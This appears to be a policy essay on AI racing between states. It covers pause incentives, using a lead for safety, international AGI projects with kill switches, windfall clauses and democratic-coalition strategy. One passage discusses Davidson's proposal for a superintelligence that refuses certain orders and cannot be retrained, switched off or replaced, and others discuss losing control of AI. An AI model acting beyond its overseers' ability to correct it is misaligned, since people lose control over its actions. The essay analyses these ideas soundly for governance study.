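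Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be, which should make a pause easier to sustain. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump has since revoked the Biden order on AI safety that they cite. A more recent sign of cooperation is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

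### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known reason to think that racing could lower *r*. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing development for six months when AI was rapidly improving itself, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but with a two-month lead the country would rush ahead for fear of China. He thought an early treaty would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it.

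The moratorium game gives this argument some support, because a large lead can make the leader willing to pause, although the follower still has a reason to race. Suppose that one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both race or both pause, and that *C* is 2. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader will pause and the follower will race. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, so the overall risk of catastrophe is 38% of 15%, or about 6%. That is much lower than the 15% risk when both race, but higher than the risk when both pause.

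How much the lead can improve safety depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. Suppose that *r* is 30% at full speed and that every six months of extra safety work halves it. Using a two-month lead for this work would cut the risk to 24%, and using a two-year lead would cut it to about 2%. But if each halving took five years, even the two-year lead would leave a risk of 23%.

It also matters how the state got its lead. If it brought dangerous AI forward by two years to gain a one-year lead, then using the whole lead for safety would still leave it with a year less for safety work than if it hadn't raced. Gaining the lead by slowing a rival down avoids this problem, though it may provoke the rival. In either case, the months a state uses for safety no longer help it gain a decisive advantage, so an official who counts the same months toward improving both *r* and *q* overestimates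 the benefit of the lead.

The American lead is much nearer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A company that slows down will therefore usually lose to an American competitor long before a Chinese one catches up. The country's lead gives its companies time for safety only if they all slow down together, which would probably take a law or an agreement.

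Anthropic nonetheless used some of its own lead. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it if progress on safety and security were unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay is evidence that a leader in a close race will sometimes slow down voluntarily.

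However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Research continues in the meantime, so most of the progress that would have fed into the model still takes place. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also leaves out gains in safety. Six weeks of security work could do a lot of good if it stopped someone from stealing the model, even if it didn't delay dangerous capabilities at all.

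Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their figures are not an independent check on that group's estimates. Neither wait would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for.

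Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take, which evidence about Chinese or American values can't settle.

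A different defence of racing relies on the leader being more careful than its rivals. In reply to StanislavKrym, the commenter RogerDearnaley suggested that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of success if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of success. If we apply his figures to two states, and racing raises the careful state's chance of leading from 50% to 70%, the chance of survival rises from 70% to 74%. Racing would then be worthwhile whatever the states' values, unless it made both programmes more than about 5% less likely to succeed. That margin is small, and the rush that helps the careful state to lead also leaves it less time to be careful. Rival programmes may also each believe that they are the more careful one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

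Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the leading government using its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has pursued AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They suggest sharing safety research with rivals, which would reduce the danger without requiring a lead. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident could have killed Americans too. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government would have to choose what to share. But a method that only helped people keep control of their systems would lower *r* whichever state led, and officials could support sharing it without agreeing on whose values were better.

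## Whether a leading state can bind itself to share

An official may accept that foreigners count as much as citizens and still want her country to win the AI race, reasoning that it could then use its lead to benefit everyone. In the earlier example, where concentration doubled a $10 trillion windfall, this plan was better than an equal split from the start only if the chance of later sharing was above about 43%. Foreigners therefore need a reason to believe that the winner will keep its word when nobody can force it to.

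### The commitment problem

A state that has not yet won has good reasons to promise to share. It doesn't have to give anything up yet, and the promise may persuade other countries to keep selling it chips and to leave its data centres alone. Once it has won, it no longer needs those countries, and sharing means giving up a lot. Other governments can foresee this, so they may not believe even a sincere promise.

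Suppose a selfish leading state has promised to share a fraction *s* of its windfall, and other countries could destroy or withhold a fraction *d* if it broke the promise. The state keeps 1 − *s* if it shares and 1 − *d* if it doesn't, so it shares only when *s* is no larger than *d*. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the others would retaliate, it shares only when *s* is no larger than 0.4*d*. Countries that could ruin half the windfall could then make it share at most a fifth. A decisive strategic advantage reduces *d* to about zero, and the state then shares only as much as it wants to. In the earlier model, a state with 4% of humanity and a *w* of 0.01 would send 19% of a very large windfall abroad, even if it had promised half.

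In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems, but it had no way to make Russia keep its promise.

A treaty can still do some good inside the leading state, because judges and opposition politicians can cite it. But foreigners have a stronger guarantee if the state gives something up before it wins, or leaves them able to hurt it afterwards.

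### A joint project with agreed votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for sharing control in advance, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. An American company held about 61% of the votes under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited every member to 40%. So the United States did once give up its voting majority over an important technology. But it still needed other countries' ground stations and telephone traffic, whereas a state with superintelligent AI might need nothing comparable.

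The AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included for their role in the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries "in good standing", and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

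That last condition matters because companies could buy equity but not votes. If they bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds without any other country. The founders' separate veto would then be the only check on the United States, and the draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits that veto.

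Founding governments also need a way to enforce their votes once the AI exists. Forethought would put half the computing power outside the United States and give every founding government access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use one without the agreement of two thirds of them. In the example above, these measures keep *d* high. They fail if the United States copies a model while it is running, or secretly builds data centres that have no switch. The threat of a shutdown also becomes less believable over time, because a government whose hospitals and power grid run on the project's AI will hesitate to switch it off.

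The arrangement would be temporary. The members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The reason, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), is that if AI improves very fast after AGI, the project could in effect become the world's government, and people would design such a government better with help from advanced AI. But five years of rapid progress might also give the United States far more bargaining power. Other countries should ask what happens if the talks fail. Shutting the project down would give everybody a reason to compromise, whereas letting the interim agreement continue would favour the country with 52%.

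Forethought only tentatively favours such a project, and worries that it would be bureaucratic and concentrate power. It also calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity.

### Countries outside the project

An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would distribute the benefits among member states. Forethought's version is more generous because it would also share them with outside countries in good standing, meaning those that attack no member and train no AI model with more than 10²⁷ calculation steps without permission. These countries would receive a share of the profits, paid access to some models, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would divide half of the 10% reserved for them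 equally among countries and half by population.

If the project made $10 trillion a year in profit, Kenya would receive about 0.06%, or $6 billion, a little over $100 per Kenyan. Americans would receive about $15,000 each, though part of that would be a return on money they had invested. The gift is still worth having, but in the earlier windfall example an equal split would do nearly four times as much good as giving away a tenth.

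The Kenyan government could not enforce any of this in practice. The project would decide by a two-thirds vote whether Kenya was in good standing, and the founders' combined 67% is just enough to decide this alone. Benefits of this kind are partly a way to get outsiders to comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes them as an incentive to sign, alongside restrictions on trade in AI products with uncertified states.

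A coalition may be even harder for outsiders to restrain than one state. *AGI and World Government* points out that other countries could threaten a single leading government with war or withhold parts it needs to make chips. A coalition would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Kenya's best protection would be disagreement among the members. If Japan and Germany could and would veto the conquest of a third country, Kenyans would be safer than under the United States alone. But all nine members might still agree to keep the profits for themselves.

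Outsiders also have reason to fear the limit on training, which would apply even if the United States and China shared the monopoly. The nuclear powers restricted other countries' access to one type of weapon, but a monopoly on superintelligence would restrict access to the main source of new inventions, and its members could maintain it indefinitely. The project could change the limit of 10²⁷ steps. If it cut the limit to a tenth each time algorithms became ten times as efficient, outsiders' own AI would never improve.

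How much outsiders lose depends on whether they receive new technology late or never. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, members' income grows by 30% a year, and welfare is logarithmic. If outsiders get every invention ten years late, they end up about one fourteenth as rich as members, and each loses a constant 2.6 units of welfare a year. If outsiders' income stays at its starting level, the annual loss grows by 0.26 units every year and passes 2.6 after ten years.

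Controlling the most dangerous systems, the usual reason for such limits, doesn't require limiting everything. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that can do AI research, while encouraging others such as forecasting. If technically feasible, this would better protect outsiders' progress, but they would still depend on the project's members for the systems that produce further progress. A treaty could also make the limit expire unless countries outside the project voted to renew it.

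### Windfall clauses and other ways to share

Companies could make promises too. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract, before any of them is extremely profitable, to donate part of any enormous profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $268 trillion, a company with $5 trillion in profit would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

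Signing is cheap because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a company with a 1% chance of reaching that level by 2060 would face an expected cost of $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The low probability also makes the promise fragile, because a company that signs at a small expected cost may later owe an enormous sum.

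The AI safety researcher Jan Leike made this objection in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argued that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high, because in a world economy of $100 trillion the company would owe about $2.3 trillion under the 2019 brackets, and it makes no sense to spend more than that to avoid paying. But if the contract had cost $10 million to draft, the company could still outspend its drafters by more than 200,000 to one. Leike knew of no legal case with a ratio close to that. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers soon stops helping, which is probably true in an honest court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* adds that courts may have no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

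OpenAI once had a similar rule, under which returns to investors above a cap would go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, before it had made any windfall. Even a clause that the company couldn't escape wouldn't bind its home government, which could tax the money first, change the law or take over the company. Such a clause therefore can't solve the commitment problem for a state.

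*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers three things countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI makes. How easily the leading state could take each one back matters most for the commitment problem.

| What foreigners receive | What the leading state gives up | How it could take this back |
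|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to AI models | Some revenue | Switch off access at any time |
| Models they can download | Exclusive use of those models | It can't, but it can withhold newer ones |
| Chips and data centres on their soil | Scarce hardware | Stop supplying parts and replacements, or use built-in controls |
| Yearly aid from taxes on AI | Part of each budget | Cut the next budget |
| Shares in AI companies, held by an international fund | Part of all future profits | Seize the shares or tax the dividends heavily |

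Releasing downloadable models is the hardest form of sharing to reverse, which also makes it dangerous if the models could help someone build a weapon. Cheap access to models that the leading state still controls is safer, but it makes foreigners dependent on that state. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could wait until another country's public services relied on its AI, then threaten to cut off access unless that country's government changed its policies.

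Shares in AI companies are a good compromise for people who need money. Dennis and colleagues describe an "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys these shares and pays out the dividends internationally. A government has to act openly to seize shares, but it can let aid decline by doing nothing. In 2023, only 5 of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Seizing foreigners' shares would also frighten other investors, which would matter to the leading state at least while it wanted foreign investment. The dividends would satisfy much of the claim to benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend, but they would give the recipients no say in how the AI is used.

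### Keeping the power to retaliate

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects that American companies will probably build superintelligence first, and asks how "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can avoid ending up at America's mercy. He argues that the United States needs their help to beat China, so they should trade it for guaranteed access to the best AI. They could host data centres, invest heavily in AI companies, and build the factories and robots that AI needs to be useful. If the United States refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Like MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Davidson's plan includes kill switches on American data centres.

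*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends a less confrontational approach, in which middle powers compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. That could make them richer. Davidson also recommends it, because AI companies would lose more by cutting off a large customer. But a country that has only adopted American AI has little leverage if the American government decides to cut it off anyway.

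In case this leverage runs out, Davidson adds a second demand, that the superintelligence refuse to help any state crush the middle powers. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. It would give up only the ability to conquer others, which he thinks may not be an important goal for it.

Such a rule is binding only if the American government can't retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. Davidson accepts that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which might seem insane to Americans. It would also be very hard to check, because inspectors would have to judge whether any group of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the AI. He compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to reverse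 it.

An AI that nobody can correct endangers everyone if its designers have made a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the rule the United States has a 20% chance of dominating other countries, which would leave a foreigner with a future worth 0.4 instead of 1. The rule cuts that chance to 5% but adds some risk of a permanent disaster worth 0. The foreigner's expected value is 0.88 without the rule and 0.97 with it, before counting the added risk, so she should accept up to about 9 percentage points of extra risk. An American who would lose nothing from American dominance should accept none. An impartial official would come close to the foreigner's answer, because about 96% of people live outside the United States.

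The plan most helps countries that have something to bargain with. Kenya makes no chipmaking equipment and has no nuclear weapons, so Britain might win guarantees for itself and leave Kenya out. Davidson also suggests that powerful military AI should obey international law, and that rule would protect Kenyans too. They might also benefit from having several strong democracies in case American democracy fails. But he concedes that more independent powers could mean more war and more racing, and that alerting governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner. A threat to arm China is particularly risky because it could start the race that the middle powers want to survive.

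### What governments have offered

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes such as medicine. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The announcement contains nothing about sharing profits, votes or access to models. The compact could still help people outside the G20, since an accident with a superintelligent system would kill them too, but it would leave the leading state's power over them unchanged.

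Britain is putting an international agreement on AI regulation ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It may not get that agreement, given the American reservations, Chinese ambitions and very tight timetable mentioned in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story.

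China has created an institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI serve all humanity. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The members include Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, so it represents many people whom Forethought's founding group would leave out. But the aims that Xinhua reports do not include giving members a vote on what China does with its own AI systems. President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), which is a small number for countries with billions of people.

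In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, or about 50 cents for each person there. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the funding sources in an earlier UN report, all of which are voluntary. They include bonds repaid from donors' future pledges, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI.

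The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in the same month. By October they were moving it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026), starting with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). The amounts in both schemes are fundraising goals, and neither scheme obliges the United States or China to share a future windfall. But skills and computers that reach Africa now would be difficult to take back later.

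## The democratic-coalition strategy under impartial scrutiny

One well-known plan is a *democratic entente*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain and keep a clear lead in advanced AI and would offer from the start to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Advocates believe the plan would be good for people everywhere, including in rival states, so it is fair to judge it by an impartial standard.

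### What the advocates propose

Aschenbrenner set out an early version of the democratic-coalition strategy in June 2024, in the chapter of Situational Awareness called "The Free World Must Prevail". He drew on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He argued that democracies had to develop superintelligence first, because a dictator with such a lead could conquer other countries and use obedient robot police to rule his own forever.

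In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei backed an "entente strategy" that he credited to a draft from RAND, an American think tank. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the hardware they need. It would use military superiority to put pressure on adversaries and offer other countries access to AI's benefits, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

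Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes a policy based on this idea for the next two years. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and prevented those companies from training models on American models' outputs. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also wants the US government to promote exports of American AI.

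Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for companies in democracies to slow down together and for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He still wants to keep chips from China, so the lead would now come more from holding China back than from the United States rushing ahead.

### Impartial and national reasons

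| Advocate | Reasons that count everyone | Reasons that favour the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Preventing a permanent dictatorship, gaining time for safety work, stopping the spread of new weapons | American national security and military pre-eminence |
| Amodei | Protecting people inside autocracies, spreading medicine and growth to poor countries | Making sure that autocracies can't overpower democracies |
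| Anthropic | Less automated repression, less pressure to skip safety tests | American security, leverage over Beijing in trade, a world market for American AI |

Aschenbrenner's reason for preferring democracy is more impartial than his title suggests. He wrote that he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can experiment and correct their mistakes. That would give a Kenyan reason to prefer a democratic lead too, provided Kenyans could help correct the mistakes.

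National and impartial reasons sometimes support different policies. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Chinese companies sell cheap and slightly inferior AI across the Global South, which gives Beijing influence there. In its good scenario, they sell to hardly anyone except a few autocracies. A Kenyan hospital would then lose its cheaper supplier and depend on an American one. An impartialist might accept this to prevent tyranny, but would still count the hospital's loss against the strategy.

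Without the national reasons, the case for the strategy has four premises:

1. Democracies would use the power well abroad.
2. They would stay democratic while they held it.
3. They could win the lead without a war.
4. They would share the benefits with outsiders.

Some critics share the strategy's aims but predict that it would fail, and a better plan might answer them. Others think that it would wrong people even if it succeeded. Someone who thinks that no coalition has the right to set terms for everyone else, for example, would object just as much to a well-executed plan.

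### Using the power well abroad

In February 2026, the journalist Robert Wright asked in his newsletter Nonzero whether American dominance would be good if the United States achieved it safely. He granted for the sake of argument that a Chinese victory would be worrying, then compared how the two countries had treated other states. China had not attacked a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. In the same period, by Wright's count, the United States broke the UN Charter by attacking Grenada, Panama, Serbia and Iraq, and then, within a year, Iran and Venezuela. He asked whether an extraterrestrial with no loyalty to either country would really conclude that China was the more dangerous one to put in charge.

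A count of violations is a poor measure of harm. It gives the 2020 air strike that killed ten people in Iraq the same weight as the 2003 invasion, and it includes the bombing of Serbia, which was meant to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. China also had less ability to fight far from home. Wright's choice to give more weight to a state's conduct abroad than at home makes less sense for a state with one-power control, because foreigners would then live under its power much as its own minorities do now. Anthropic points to Chinese security agencies' use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and to Chinese exports of such tools to other autocrats. Wright's list is a good reason to expect that American power would not be gentle, but it doesn't show that Chinese power would be gentler, and he didn't claim that it would.

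Amodei's description of the danger also applies to any country. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that if one country's military controlled the most powerful AI, a war against it would be like a war between mice and humans. Brazilians would be equally outmatched whether that country was the United States or China. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs objects on ethical grounds that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and is helping to hand terrible power to the American military. Amodei does rank democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. But he sees arming democracies as the only way to defeat autocracies.

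Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but supports using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* concludes that he considers the same tools legitimate abroad. That slightly overstates his position, because he also wants an international taboo against the worst uses, and thought in 2024 that democracies would probably only need to unblock information, not spread propaganda.

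However, the detailed legal protections Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) are mostly for Americans. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk. He would allow fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, under rules that make their use accountable to courts and senior officers. An impartialist would want any foreigners who came under the coalition's power to have the same protections as Americans and a court in which to claim them.

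The advocates also disagree about what the strategy should do for the 17% of humanity who live in China, the people with the most to gain from less repression. A two-year lead would not free them, because their government could run its surveillance on two-year-old AI. Amodei hopes that uncensored information and AI assistants for dissidents would gradually undermine autocracies. Aschenbrenner's deal guarantees rivals that the winners won't interfere in their affairs. Keeping that guarantee would protect everyone else from Chinese domination but leave people in China as repressed as they are now. If the coalition openly planned to undermine the CCP, the party would have little reason to accept the deal.

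### Staying democratic

Amodei worries that AI would replace soldiers and officials who might refuse unlawful orders, leaving too few "fingers on the button", and he notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. In his June essay, he requires coalition members to have safeguards like the ones he proposes. The United States, which is supposed to lead the coalition, does not yet meet this requirement because its agencies can still legally buy the data he wants to protect.

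His company's dispute with the Pentagon is a small test of how a government responds to such limits. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder. It sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel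 designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

This is evidence that private promises are a weak safeguard. A company can write limits into its contracts, but the government can punish it for insisting on them and look for a supplier that demands fewer limits. Anyone relying on the strategy should therefore want the limits written into law before the military has the systems.

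The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether the United States will remain a democracy. Refusing a contractual limit is different from carrying out mass surveillance, and the government has a respectable argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Amodei himself thinks AI companies need close watching. The company was also able to sue, and it won one of the two cases, which it could hardly have done in China. And these are the actions of one administration, whose successor might accept the limits or go further in rejecting them.

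In the dispute, even the company that resisted the Pentagon sought protection from mass surveillance only for Americans. Its other condition, on autonomous weapons, would have protected people abroad as well.

In Anthropic's good scenario, every company at the frontier is American. If American democracy failed, Japan and Germany would have only older systems, or whatever access the US government still allowed them. This weakens one reason to think a coalition is safer than a single country, which is that its other members could resist if one stopped being a democracy. The risk also grows with the length of the lead. If the leading country had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy (an invented figure), the risk would be 2% over a two-year lead and 39% over fifty years. An "eternal 1991" therefore requires far more confidence in American institutions than a temporary lead does.

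### Winning the lead without a war

Aschenbrenner himself doubted that the lead would come peacefully. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because each side would want to disable the other's data centres before the other pulled irreversibly ahead. He also saw a real chance of a world war centred on Taiwan's chip factories. His remedy was to get so far ahead that China would see it couldn't win, and then offer it a deal. But China could attack before then, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Anthropic is more optimistic and describes an overwhelming American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression.

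Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter attack. He objects that Amodei has not explained how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. These doubts are about whether the strategy would work, and someone who wants democracies to win could share all of them.

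Chip controls give the advocates some support. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and China has not gone to war over it. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier, so nobody has yet seen how China would respond to falling two years behind in a technology that both countries considered decisive.

Anthropic also argues that China will be readier to cooperate on safety if America has a large lead, but there is some evidence against this. The two governments agreed on their hotline for AI incidents when the lead was still small. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained about the American action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said it made life very hard for people in China who wanted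 safety rules. One remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but it fits the common pattern in which foreign threats strengthen hardliners.

### Sharing the benefits and writing the rules

Amodei thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His dream scenario is for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which would raise incomes about sixfold in a decade. The IMF, assuming much less powerful AI, estimated a gain of nearly 4% for sub-Saharan Africa over the same period. Amodei says his scenario won't happen by default and would take a huge effort by governments, charities and companies. A lead in AI makes that effort possible but doesn't guarantee it.

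The offer also has conditions. In 2024, Amodei wanted countries to receive the benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. Those disadvantages would fall largely on people who never chose their government. If a dictator refuses to join, his subjects, who already lack freedom, also go without the new medicines. Conditions might still be right if they persuaded enough dictators to reform, but an impartialist would exempt vaccines and crops, which do little to strengthen a regime.

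Enlarging the coalition does not automatically make it fairer. In the earlier model of a large windfall, suppose that a coalition gives every member the same amount and counts an outsider as a tenth of a member:

| Members' share of humanity | Each member's amount, relative to an equal share | Each outsider's amount | Equal split that does as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.4 | 0.74 | 81% |
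| 40% | 2.2 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.12 | 77% |
| 100% | 1 | – | 100% |

If each member of a favoured group takes ten times as much as each outsider, a small group still leaves most of the money for others, but a large one doesn't. As the coalition grows, its new members gain but the people still outside become poorer, and it does more good than the single state only once it includes about 84% of humanity. A coalition that stopped growing at 40% would have to give each outsider much more than a tenth of a member's share to do as much good as a single state that gave them a tenth.

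In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) of the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation, raises a different objection about countries outside the coalition. He observes that developing countries appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits, although their weak health systems and cyber defences leave them among the most exposed to AI's dangers. His objection is partly ethical, since people who have to follow rules should have some part in writing them. It is also practical, because an engineered virus would spread regardless of alliances, and inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the danger is, not only in friendly countries. He proposes a United Nations process on verification and an authority, broader than any one coalition, that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

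Amodei can reply that he hopes the whole world will eventually join, and that waiting for everyone to agree may take too long. Ryan concedes that verification is hard. The United States rejected an inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001 after years of negotiation. The authority he proposes would also need a way to restrain the United States and China, which the United Nations has never had.

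Ryan cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that rivals can build broad institutions together. Aschenbrenner cites it as evidence of what American leadership can achieve, since the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and used its power to enforce the bargain. The timing supports Ryan's reading, because American proposals for international control failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The treaty was signed in 1968, when the Soviet Union could also destroy its enemies and both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

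### Whether anyone would control the winner's AI

All four premises assume that the winners would control their AI. The physicist Max Tegmark denied this in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), and argued that the entente would fail whatever one's ethics or politics. He called the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thought AI that matches people at essentially all mental work would probably arrive before anyone knew how to control it, and that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one. If he is right, which country has the better values makes little difference, because neither would control the AI.

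Tegmark would instead let countries develop "tool AI", which people can control, as fast as they like, but require developers of anything more general to show quantitatively that it is safe, as makers of jet engines and drugs do. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest. This works only if both governments share his view of the danger. One commenter suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is more likely, and guessed that Amodei fears the second much more. Tegmark's plan isn't fully impartial either, because once the two powers had their standards, he would have them jointly "strong-arm" the rest of the world into following.

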